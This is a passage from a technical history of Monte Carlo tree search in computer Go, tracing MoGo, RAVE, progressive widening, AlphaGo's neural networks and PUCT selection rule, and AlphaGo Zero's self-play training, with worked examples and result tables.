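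In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly state that they took the tree structure from Crazy Stone and the selection rule from Kocsis and Szepesvári, and they thank Coulom for sharing his experience. MoGo adds one position to the tree per playout, which saves memory and time compared with UCT as first published, where one episode could add many.

MoGo scores a playout as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In the following example, Black can play A or B, and White can answer either move with x or y. The program tries untried moves first. Once it has tried every move in a position, it uses UCB1 to choose the one with the highest win rate plus bonus for the side to move.

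1. Black has tried neither move. The program picks A, stores the resulting position and runs a playout, which Black wins.
2. The program picks B because it is untried. Black loses the playout.
3. A scores 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 and B scores 0 + 1.18 = 1.18, so the program picks A. The position after A is already in the tree, so White needs a reply. The program tries x, and Black wins.
4. A scores 2.05 and B scores 1.48. The program picks A again and tries White's other reply, y. Black loses.
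5. A has won two playouts out of three and scores 1.63. B has lost its only playout but scores 1.67, because it has had fewer trials. The program picks B and the reply x, and Black loses.
6. A scores 1.70 and B scores 1.27, so the program returns to A. White's reply x now scores 1.18 and y scores 2.18, because White lost the playout after x and won the one after y. The position after y is in the tree too, so the program tries a Black move there and stores a position one level deeper. Black loses.

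The table gives Black's wins and the number of visits after each iteration:

| Iteration | Root | A | A, x | A, y | B | B, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 1/1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/1 | – | – | 0/1 | – |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2/2 | 1/1 | – | 0/1 | – |
| 4 | 2/4 | 2/3 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 | – |
| 5 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| 6 | 2/6 | 2/4 | 1/1 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0/1 |

The program has started to prefer White's better reply to A, and A's win rate has dropped from 100% to 50%. The tree is already lopsided. It extends three moves deep after A and y but does not yet contain the position after B and y.

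MoGo ran one playout from each new position. Gelly reported that running several made the program much weaker for the same total number of playouts, because its tree then contained fewer positions. A promising position receives more playouts anyway, through the positions that the program later adds below it.

The team also tried to correct for drifting averages by giving old results less weight than new ones, but this made MoGo play worse. Gelly and colleagues suggest some reasons in their slides. If the program took a long time to refute a move, a human or computer opponent may well miss the refutation too. Discounting also favours moves that the program has searched less deeply, since it has not yet found the replies that refute them.

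### Where MoGo's strength came from

MoGo's first version chose the moves in its random games almost uniformly. It avoided filling its own eyes and favoured captures, but used no other Go knowledge. On CGOS, a server where Go programs play each other around the clock, it had an Elo rating of about 1,650 on the 9 by 9 board. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should win about 75% of their games. The server fixes GNU Go's rating at 1,800, so this version of MoGo should have won about 30% of its games against GNU Go.

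By November MoGo's rating was about 2,200. In tests with 70,000 playouts per move, the team measured how much of the improvement came from better playouts. MoGo won 46.9% of its games against GNU Go with uniform playouts, 65% with its August playouts, 70.5% with September's, 77.5% with October's and 81% with November's.

In the improved playouts, a player responds to the opponent's last move by the first of these rules that applies:

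1. If the last move put some of the player's stones in atari, play a move that saves them.
2. If a move on one of the eight points around the last move fits a simple 3 by 3 pattern, play it. The patterns include cuts, which separate enemy stones, and hane, which bend around them.
3. If the player can capture something anywhere on the board, capture it.
4. Otherwise, play a random legal move.

When several moves qualify under a rule, the program picks one at random.

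Bouzy had already put 3 by 3 patterns into Indigo's playouts, and Wang and Gelly credit him. They applied the patterns only around the last move, so that a playout contains sequences of sensible replies. When they used the same patterns to choose moves anywhere on the board, the playouts became less accurate.

Wang and Gelly also measured several other changes against GNU Go:

| Change | Win rate before | Win rate after |
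|---|---|---|
| Thinking time from 5 to 60 seconds per move, uniform playouts | 26% | 51.5% |
| Uniform to pattern playouts, 70,000 per move | 41.2% | 80% |
| First-play urgency from 1.4 to 1.0 | 37.5% | 45% |
| Searching only moves near important groups, 13 by 13 board | 27% | 56% |

Improving the playouts therefore helped more than giving the program twelve times as much thinking time. The rise from 46.9% to 81% corresponds to about 270 Elo points, roughly half of MoGo's gain on the server between July and November. This is only an estimate, because a gain against one opponent may not carry over to others. Running the search on four processors added another 100 points.

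First-play urgency addresses a weakness of UCB1, which tries every option once before it repeats any. The empty 9 by 9 board has 81 possible moves, and most positions in the tree never receive that many visits. MoGo instead gives every untried move a fixed score. If that score is 1, a move that wins its first playout scores more than 1 and is tried again immediately, while MoGo soon switches from a losing move to an untried one. According to the slides, the gain was 50 Elo points. The difference in the table is slightly less than two standard errors.

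At the end of 2006, a member of the computer-Go mailing list suggested that the top programs owed their strength mostly to UCT. Gelly disagreed. He wrote that UCT made a great difference compared with having no tree, but that MoGo had used it from the start, when its rating was 1,650, so UCT alone was far from enough. He also recalled that Coulom had gained only about 5 to 10% against GNU Go by switching Crazy Stone from its old search to UCT. This recollection is second-hand, but it is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two selection rules, and it suggests that the adaptive tree mattered much more than the choice of rule.

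### Stronger playouts can make a weaker program

In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007), Gelly and Silver tried to make the players in the playouts as strong as possible by using an evaluation function learned from self-play. Playouts guided by this function did better than random ones but worse than those guided by MoGo's handwritten rules, even though the rules made a weaker player on their own. David Silver, then at the University of Alberta, later led the AlphaGo project.

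Playouts are used to estimate who is winning, and two weak players can give a good estimate if their mistakes cancel out. If Black often misses the move that kills a group and White equally often misses the move that saves it, the average result may still be about right. A player that attacks well but defends badly will distort the average, even if it wins many games.

Silver and Tesauro later turned this idea into a training method, simulation balancing, which adjusts the playout rules until the average result from a position matches the value found by a deep search. The program Erica used it to set 2,000 parameters for the 9 by 9 board. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud (2013), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, report that other programmers had mixed results and that balancing sometimes made the program weaker. Most strong programs still relied on handwritten patterns and rules, which programmers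 kept or rejected based on test games.

### RAVE

Basic MCTS estimates the value of each move in each position separately. Rapid action value estimation (RAVE) gets more data about each move from the same playouts by using the all-moves-as-first heuristic inside the tree. For each move in a position, it keeps a direct average of the results of playouts in which the player made the move immediately, and a RAVE average that also includes playouts in which the player made it later.

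RAVE estimates are quick but can be wrong. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, therefore combine the two averages:

score = (1 − β) × direct average + β × RAVE average

β = √( k / (3N + k) )

Here N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and k is the value of N at which both averages count equally. At first β is close to 1 and the program relies mainly on RAVE. As N grows, β falls towards 0 and the program gives more weight to the direct results.

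In one of their illustrations, move a has lost both playouts in which Black played it at once, but Black won three of the five playouts in which it came later. Move b has won two out of three directly and two out of five by RAVE. If those percentages stayed the same as the search continued, with k = 1,000, the scores would be:

| Simulations (N) | β | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
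| 100 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

Gelly and Silver tested RAVE in matches of 2,300 games against GNU Go, with 3,000 simulations per move. MoGo won 24% of its games without RAVE and between 50% and 60% with it, depending on k. It did best when k was 1,000 or more, so the RAVE average was more reliable than the direct average until a position had received thousands of simulations.

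They then gave MoGo a starting estimate for moves it had not tried. When MoGo adds a position to the tree, it starts each move with some imaginary simulations, whose results come from a learned evaluation function. Fifty imaginary simulations per move worked best and raised the win rate from 60% to 69%. With 10,000 real simulations per move, the same program won 82% of its games, and with ten minutes per game it won 92%.

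A later version replaced the formula for β with one that minimises the expected squared error of the score. The direct average is unbiased but noisy when there are few results. The RAVE average is less noisy, but has a bias b that more simulations do not remove. With n direct results and m RAVE results, in a roughly even position, the best weight is

β = m / (n + m + 4nmb²)

With a bias of 0.1, β is 0.69 after 10 direct results and 200 RAVE results, and 0.02 after a hundred times as many of each. The derivation treats the two averages as independent, but they are not, because they come from the same playouts. The formula still added about 80 Elo points on the 9 by 9 board and more than 100 on the full board.

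RAVE does badly when the timing of a move matters. Couëtoux and colleagues show a position in which White has only one winning move. If White plays it after a nearby point has been filled, it puts White's own stones in atari. In most playouts White plays it too late, so its RAVE average is very low, and the program Fuego failed to find the move.

In Wang and Gelly's early tests of MoGo with plain UCT, multiplying the exploration bonus by 0.05 cut the program's win rate from about 40% to 3%. With RAVE, the program played best with no exploration bonus. Gelly and Silver explain that a move the program does not choose now will often occur later in the same playout, so its RAVE average continues to improve without deliberate exploration. They could run thorough tests only with tens of thousands of simulations per move, and expected that exploration might matter again with millions.

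By 2007 the best-known UCT program played best without the upper confidence bound that gives UCT its name. The guarantee that UCT eventually finds the best move depends on that bound, but Gelly and colleagues argued in their 2012 survey that the guarantee hardly mattered in Go, because the program visits most positions in the tree only a few times. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud went further and wrote that the bandit formula was not fundamental to the success of MCTS on large problems, and that playouts and Go knowledge in the tree were much more important.

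### Progressive widening and unpruning

RAVE helps a program choose among many moves, but a position on the full board can have more than 300. In 2007 two groups independently found ways to consider the likeliest moves first without permanently excluding the rest. One of these methods was progressive widening, which Coulom used in Crazy Stone. *Current Frontiers in Computer Go* (Rimmel, Teytaud and colleagues, 2010) gives a general form of it, in which the program considers only the nᴷ highest-ranked moves after n simulations, with K between ¼ and ½. If K is ½, the program considers 10 moves after 100 simulations and 100 moves after 10,000. If K is ¼, it considers 3 moves after 100 simulations and 10 after 10,000. Even a random ranking can help, because the program then tries a few moves repeatedly instead of trying every move once.

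Chaslot and colleagues at Maastricht called their version progressive unpruning. It first cuts all but a few moves in a position and then restores the others as the number of simulations grows. They combined it with progressive bias, which adds a term to the UCT score:

H / n

H is the program's prior rating of the move, and n is the number of times it has tried it. If H is 1, the term adds 1 to the score after one trial, 0.1 after ten and 0.01 after a hundred. Rimmel and colleagues call this formula "progressive unpruning", although the Maastricht group used that name for gradually returning pruned moves to the search.

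Temporary pruning can still lose games. In the *Twenty-seventh KGS Computer Go Tournament*, Crazy Stone could have saved eight stones against MoGo by capturing five, and would probably have won, but it played elsewhere. Coulom found that the program had considered the capture. The move it played instead looked safe because the program had pruned White's strongest answer.

In 2008 Chaslot and colleagues also divided MCTS into the four steps that most textbooks now use: selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation (called backup here). Wang and Gelly had described MoGo as having two parts, a tree search and a random simulation. Rimmel and colleagues called the steps descent, evaluation, update and growth. These descriptions differ mostly in naming, since MoGo already carried out all four steps in 2006.

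### Games against professionals

Above 1 kyu, amateur Go ranks run from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan. On the 9 by 9 board, MoGo became the first program to beat a professional in 2007, winning a game against Guo Juan (5 dan) with ten minutes for each player. In 2008 it beat Catalin Taranu (5 dan) with more time for each player. In 2009 Fuego, an open-source program from the University of Alberta, beat Zhou Junxun (9 dan), who had won a major international title two years earlier.

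On the full board, programs still needed a head start, or handicap:

| Year | Program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8 and 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| 2009 | MoGo | A 1-dan professional | 6 |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |

The table lists only wins, each in a single game. At a conference on Jeju Island in 2009, Fuego beat Zhou on the small board, but no program beat him on the full board with a seven-stone handicap. Rimmel and colleagues concluded that a win at that handicap against a top player was still almost impossible, despite MoGo's success a few months earlier.

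Gelly and Silver report that MoGo also relied on 800 processors of Huygens, the Dutch national supercomputer, to beat Zhou. More computing power reliably made MCTS programs stronger. On the 13 by 13 board, each doubling of simulations gained MoGo about 100 Elo points. But processors running in parallel cannot use the results of each other's unfinished playouts, so 800 of them are less useful than one processor that is 800 times as fast.

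Ratings from regular play are better evidence of a program's strength than exhibition games. On KGS, where programs played people on the full board, the best traditional programs had reached about 5 or 6 kyu. MoGo and Crazy Stone reached 2 kyu in 2007. Zen, by an anonymous Japanese programmer, became the first program to hold a dan rank, and by 2011 it was 4 dan, in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players. Zen used RAVE, with much more Go knowledge in its playouts. Older programs also improved when MCTS was added to their existing Go knowledge. Many Faces of Go rose to 2 dan and Aya to 1 dan.

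### Other games

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spread quickly because it needs only the rules of a game. This was a particular advantage in general game playing, a competition in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before playing it. Nobody can write an evaluation function for such a game in advance, and MCTS programs soon dominated the competition.

The method also suited Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The program MoHex won the Computer Olympiad's Hex tournament in 2009. RAVE works well in Hex because, as in Go, stones stay where the players put them, so a move that is good later is often good now. Variants of RAVE also did well in Havannah, another connection game.

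Programmers adapted MCTS for games that already had good evaluation functions, such as Amazons, where players try to trap each other's pieces, and Lines of Action, where they try to gather their own. In these games it can help to stop a playout early and evaluate the position reached, as Tesauro and Galperin had done in backgammon.

### The level before AlphaGo

Progress then slowed. In 2013 and 2014, Crazy Stone beat two 9-dan professionals, Yoshio Ishida and Norimoto Yoda, with a four-stone handicap. Programs could compete with professionals on the 9 by 9 board, and MoGo, using a huge book of openings, played better than professionals on the 7 by 7 board. On the full board, though, the best programs of early 2015 played at the level of strong amateurs, and none had beaten a professional without a handicap.

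Some of these programs' weaknesses came from the playouts. A semeai is a race between two groups in which each can survive only by capturing the other. A strong player can often see who will win, but winning may require a precise sequence of moves that rarely occurs in random play. Rimmel and colleagues point out that playouts may give each side about a 50% chance even when the race is decided. The tree search can correct this only by covering the whole fight, and on the full board a program can delay finding out that it has lost the race by playing moves elsewhere. Programmers wrote special rules for some of these situations, but Chaslot, Fiter and colleagues still listed semeais among the important problems that a better selection formula did not solve in *Adding expert knowledge and exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*.

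## AlphaGo: neural networks guide the search

AlphaGo searched a tree much as Crazy Stone and MoGo had, but it used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. Earlier programs had already learned to suggest moves from human games. By 2013 the best predictors matched a strong player's move about 41% of the time, but they played poorly without a search. In December 2014 two groups published networks that predicted moves better and could also play well without a search.

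### Networks that predict expert moves

Both groups used convolutional neural networks, which process the board in layers. Each layer applies small filters at every point, and later layers combine the local patterns into larger ones. The final layer gives each point a probability, and training adjusts the filters to raise the probability of the moves that experts played.

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained eight-layer networks that predicted 41.1% of moves in professional games and 44.4% in games between strong players on KGS. Without looking ahead, the networks beat GNU Go in about 86% of games and won 12 to 14% against Fuego, which had ten seconds per move.

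The twelve-layer network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) predicted 55% of moves. One of its developers, a 6-dan amateur, predicted 52% on a sample of the same positions. Greater depth explains only part of the network's lead over Clark and Storkey's Edinburgh network. Its input also included how recently each stone had been played, which is a strong clue to the next move. Clark and Storkey had left this information out because they wanted their network to choose moves based on the stones on the board rather than learn to play near the last move.

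More accurate networks played much better. A small network that predicted 37.5% of moves won 3% of its games against GNU Go, one that predicted 48% won 62%, and the twelve-layer network won 97%. The twelve-layer network also roughly matched Pachi, a strong open-source MCTS program, when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts per move, but won only 11% of games when Pachi ran 100,000.

Clark and Storkey had proposed running a network alongside a tree search to prioritize moves. Maddison and colleagues did this, but their network could evaluate only about 850 positions per second, while the search ran 47,000 playouts per second. They therefore let the search continue while a graphics processor (GPU) evaluated new positions in batches, and added the results to the tree as they arrived. With 100,000 playouts per move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games.

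In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) at Facebook trained four networks of different sizes, which predicted between 56.4% and 57.3% of moves, slightly more than before. Training networks to predict the next three moves instead of one raised the win rate against Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points. Their best network won 73% of its games against Pachi with 100,000 playouts and held a rank of 3 dan on KGS without any search.

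Their search used the network only to pick the most probable moves, usually three or five, and then applied ordinary UCT to them, ignoring their probabilities. The search played better when it considered fewer moves. With 1,000 playouts, one version beat its own network in 85% of games when it considered up to 20 moves and in 92% when it considered three. But the shortlist sometimes left out the one local move that would save or kill a group.

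### AlphaGo's training stages

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training.

The first stage produced a policy network, which gives a probability for each move. The team trained it on about 28 million positions from games between KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan, and it correctly predicted up to 57.0% of moves in games not used in training. The team also trained a much simpler policy for playouts. It predicted only 24.2% of moves but chose each one in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network.

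The network's speed mattered in AlphaGo's search. The most accurate version of the network averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took more than eleven times as long as the version used in matches. It won 69% of games against the match version when both played without search, but AlphaGo won only 5% when it used the slower version in its search.

In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch, training made the winners' moves more probable and the losers' moves less probable. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, which used 100,000 playouts.

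The third stage produced a value network, which estimates the result of a position as a number between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The first attempt used complete human games and failed. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated over 30 million games by self-play and took a single position from each:

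1. Pick a random move number, and let the original policy network play both sides until just before it.
2. Make one legal move at random.
3. Let the improved policy network finish the game, and record the position after the random move together with the final result.

With this data, the errors were 0.226 and 0.234, so the network generalized to new positions. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as averages of playouts by the improved policy network and took 15,000 times less computation.

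However, AlphaGo used the original policy network to suggest moves in the search, because it worked better there than the stronger one. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on a single best move. Gelly and Silver had similarly found that using stronger players in MoGo's playouts did not always make the program stronger.

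### How AlphaGo scores a leaf

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a fast playout to the end of the game gives a result z of +1 or −1. The score of the leaf is

V = (1 − λ) v + λ z

and AlphaGo sets λ to ½. Suppose that the value network rates a position at +0.3, which corresponds to a 65% chance of winning, but the player wins only 12 of 40 playouts from it. The playouts average −0.4, so the position's combined value is −0.05, or slightly worse than even.

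Silver and colleagues cite Tesauro and Galperin's truncated backgammon rollouts as a basis for using a value function. AlphaGo's estimate combines a truncated rollout of length zero with a complete rollout.

Backup averages these results along the path, as in MoGo. AlphaGo expands the tree more slowly, adding a position only after about 40 playouts have passed through it. The policy network then evaluates the position once, and the tree stores the resulting probability of each move, called its prior. A simpler pattern-based policy supplies temporary priors until the network finishes. At the end of the search, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

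AlphaGo runs many simulations at once, and they could all follow the same path before any of them returns a result. AlphaGo prevents this by temporarily counting three extra losses for every move on a path in progress, so that other simulations tend to take different paths.

### The selection rule

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest score

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

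where Q is the move's average value so far, P is its prior, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant that controls exploration. Here is an example with c = 1.5 and 15 visits:

| Move | Value Q | Prior P | Visits n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
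| Third | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

AlphaGo searches the second move next. If that simulation returns −1, the second move's score drops to 0.26 and AlphaGo searches the first move in the following simulation.

UCB1 would have picked the third move, because its bonus depends only on the number of visits. In AlphaGo's rule the prior scales the bonus, so the program picks an unlikely move only if it has had good results or the other moves have been visited many times. The rule also does not require the program to try every move once, since an untried move with a prior of 0.001 would have a bonus of only 0.006 in this position. AlphaGo therefore needed neither progressive widening nor RAVE. Silver and colleagues say RAVE brought no apparent benefit once the policy network supplied priors.

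AlphaGo's rule also drops UCB1's logarithm. In the earlier example of two moves that win 55% and 45% of the time, UCB1 gives the weaker move about 880 of 10,000 simulations. With c = 1.5, AlphaGo's rule gives it about 70 if its prior is 0.1, and about 670 if the network wrongly gives it a prior of 0.9. A bad prior wastes simulations, but the search can overcome it. Under AlphaGo's rule, the weaker move's visits grow with the square root of N instead of the logarithm of N, so the rule eventually gives it more simulations than UCB1 does. With a prior of 0.1, this takes about 20 million simulations.

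### Two meanings of PUCT

Silver and colleagues call their formula "a variant of the PUCT algorithm" and cite an article that Christopher Rosin published in a journal in 2011. An earlier version is Rosin (2009), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Episode Context*. Neither the name PUCT nor AlphaGo's formula appears there. Rosin's algorithm is PUCB, for "Predictor + UCB", and it addresses a single bandit problem in which a predictor gives each option i a weight Mᵢ before play begins. On trial t, it picks the option with the highest

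(average reward of i) + √(3 ln t / 2nᵢ) − (2 / Mᵢ) √(ln t / t)

The first two terms are almost UCB1. The third is a penalty that is large for options with a low weight and shrinks as t grows.

Rosin proved that the regret of PUCB is at most 17 √(n ln n) / M*, where n is now the total number of trials and M* is the weight of the best option. UCB1's worst-case regret is of order √(K n ln n) for K options. Ignoring constants, the predictor helps if it gives the best option a weight above 1/√K, which is about 5% for the 361 points of a Go board. Rosin also showed that if the predictor supplies the probability that each option is best, the weights should be proportional to the square roots of those probabilities. The proof does not cover AlphaGo's rule, and Rosin left open whether PUCB could be adapted for a full Go program.

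In Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud (2013), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*, PUCT stands for "Polynomial Upper Confidence Trees". The purpose was to make UCT converge in problems with infinitely many actions, such as deciding how much power each plant in an electricity network should produce. Their score for an action is

(average value) + √(Nᵉ / n)

where the exponent e depends on depth and is always below ½. "Polynomial" refers to the power of N that replaces UCB1's logarithm. The bonus is close to the one Shah and colleagues later used to repair the proof of UCT. There is no predictor. The algorithm draws actions from a sampler and adds them to the tree by progressive widening, very slowly at the settings the proof requires. Even with only one decision left, the second action enters after 128 visits and the third after 2,187.

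Applied to the three moves in the example, the rules disagree. For the rules other than AlphaGo's, the table converts the values to a scale from 0 to 1. It leaves out progressive widening and sets e to 0.4:

| Rule | First move | Second move | Third move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 1.29 | 1.76 | 2.83 | Third |
| Polynomial upper confidence trees | 1.09 | 1.46 | 2.22 | Third |
| PUCB | −0.19 | −1.16 | −5.79 | First |
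| AlphaGo | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.29 | Second |

AlphaGo's formula has a predictor, like Rosin's, and a power of N, like that of Auger and colleagues, but it is not a special case of either. The AlphaGo paper cites Rosin but not the 2013 paper by Auger and colleagues, although the latter is the one whose algorithm is named PUCT.

The name may still come from Rosin. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Christopher D. Rosin*, his Go program, Greenpeep, used an improvement of UCT "dubbed PUCT". PUCT would be a natural name for PUCB applied to trees, by analogy with UCT. In *PUCT formula*, a message to the computer-Go mailing list, Sheppard (2018) noted that the paper on AlphaGo's successor also cited Rosin for a formula he had not published. Sheppard asked which formula the program used.

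### What each component contributed

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with some of its components removed. Every version ran on one machine with five seconds per move. Versions without the policy network used the simpler pattern-based priors.

| Move suggestions | Evaluation of leaves | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network | Playouts only | 2,416 |
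| Policy network | Value network only | 2,177 |
| Patterns | Value network and playouts | 2,077 |
| Patterns | Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network, no search | None | 1,517 |
| Patterns | Playouts only | 1,457 |

On the same scale, Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Zen 1,888. AlphaGo with patterns and playouts alone was much weaker than either, so its advantage did not come from better playouts. Removing the policy network lowered AlphaGo's rating the most, by 813 points, compared with 713 for the playouts and 474 for the value network.

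With the policy network in place, AlphaGo did better with playouts alone than with the value network alone, though the ratings exaggerate the difference. A gap of 239 points implies that the playout version should win about 80% of games between the two, but it won 61%. The version that combined both methods beat each single-method version in at least 95% of games, which suggests that the two methods make different mistakes. The value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players, while a playout follows one weakly played game to a definite result.

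The complete program won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It also won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen after giving each a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo had more hardware than either opponent. It ran on 48 processors and 8 GPUs, while Crazy Stone ran on 32 processors and Zen on 8, both without GPUs. AlphaGo needed the GPUs to run its networks fast enough, and its rating fell by about 700 points with only one GPU.

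### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional who had won the previous three European championships. It ran on many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. AlphaGo won all five formal games, one by 2½ points and four by resignation, and became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. They also played five informal games with much less thinking time, and Fan Hui won two of them. Both sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match.

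AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in these games than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the policy network selecting positions better and the value network evaluating them more precisely.

Fan Hui was far from the top of the professional ranks. Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional from South Korea, had won many international titles. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016, according to a course timeline from the University of Alberta.

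Lee won the fourth game. At move 78, he played an unexpected wedge between Black's stones in the centre. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake on the next move, but that the value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87. DeepMind's team later said that AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a person playing Lee's move at about one in 10,000.

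These statements are the main evidence that the search failed. If the search used that probability as the prior, it would have given the move low priority beforehand. With c = 5, the value used in the Fan Hui match, the bonus for the untried move would be only 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the position, or 2.5 percentage points of winning chance. The delay until move 87 is also consistent with the search missing the correct continuation until the game had nearly reached it. Tian and Zhu reported that their program missed critical local moves because its network ranked them too low. AlphaGo never excluded a move completely, but its selection rule can be extremely slow to find the right line in traps like those Orseau and Munos studied.

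The low prior on Lee's wedge cannot fully explain AlphaGo's 79th move, because the wedge was already on the board and the search no longer had to find it. Either the search explored a later move in the sequence too little, or it reached the important positions and the value network and playouts evaluated them incorrectly. The visit counts from that search could show which happened. Few visits to Lee's best continuation would suggest a problem with the selection rule and its priors, while many visits with a score favouring AlphaGo would suggest a problem with the evaluation.

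## AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and Expert Iteration: search trains the network

In the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui, the search used the neural networks but did not help train them. For the version that beat Lee Sedol, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that the whole program played against itself, and repeated this process several times.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, took all its training data from its own searches. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a program that began with random play and trained without human games. Its search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The network learned to predict those moves, so the next search started from better predictions.

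### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For any position it gives a probability p for each move and a value v between −1 and +1, which estimates the result for the player to move. The network sees only the stones on the board, the previous seven positions and whose turn it is. Its weights start out random, and training repeats four steps:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before every move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
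2. For each position, the program stores the share of visits that each move received, π. When the game ends, it adds the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position won and −1 if that player lost.
3. Training draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
4. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over the self-play. With 400 games, 55% is two standard errors above an even score, so a network seldom passes by luck.

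The steps run in parallel on different machines. The search uses AlphaGo's selection rule but is otherwise simpler, and it runs no playouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree at once, and the network supplies both the move probabilities and the value that goes back up the path.

Training minimises the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares. The third is a small penalty on large weights θ, which makes the network less likely to memorise its data.

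Suppose that a search divides its 1,600 visits among four moves:

| Move | Network's probability p | Visits | Target π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 800 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 480 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 240 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 80 | 0.05 |

The network gave B a higher probability than A, but the search ranked A higher. The cross-entropy is 1.24, and it would fall to its minimum of 1.14 if the network matched the target exactly. Training on this position moves probability from B to A whether the player won or lost. If the network gave the position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is 0.64 and training raises the value. If the player lost, the squared error is 1.44 and training lowers the value.

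The original AlphaGo's self-play training penalised a loser's good moves along with the bad ones, so it needed many games for these errors to average out. In AlphaGo Zero, the search evaluates the moves in each position separately, regardless of who wins the game.

Silver and colleagues present the loop as a form of policy iteration, a method for solving Markov decision processes that dates from 1960. Policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of the current way of playing and using those values to find a better one. AlphaGo Zero uses search to improve its play and the results of games played with search to evaluate it. Exact policy iteration is guaranteed to improve every round until it reaches the best policy. AlphaGo Zero's search and network are both approximate, so it lacks this guarantee and relies on the 400-game test instead.

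### Temperature and root noise

If the program always played its most-visited move, its games would be too similar to teach it much. It therefore picks a move with probability proportional to

(visits)^(1/τ)

where τ is a parameter called the temperature. In the example, a temperature of 1 gives A, B, C and D their visit shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A temperature of ½ changes these to 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%, and as the temperature approaches zero the program always plays A. AlphaGo Zero uses a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game and close to zero after that. In matches it plays the most-visited move throughout.

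Another danger is that the loop confirms its own mistakes. If the network gives a good move almost no probability, the search may never try it. The move then gets a target of zero, and the network learns to keep ignoring it. AlphaGo Zero guards against this by adding noise to the probabilities at the root:

P = 0.75 p + 0.25 η

Here η is a set of random numbers that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. At AlphaGo Zero's setting, most of the noise falls on roughly a dozen of the 362 possible moves, and these change from one search to the next. If a move with a probability of 0.001 receives a fifth of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.05. With an exploration constant of 1.5, its bonus after 400 visits to the root would be 1.5 instead of 0.03, so the search will almost certainly try it. If the move is bad, the search soon stops exploring it.

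### AlphaGo Zero's results

The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, under the time limits of the Seoul match. It ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

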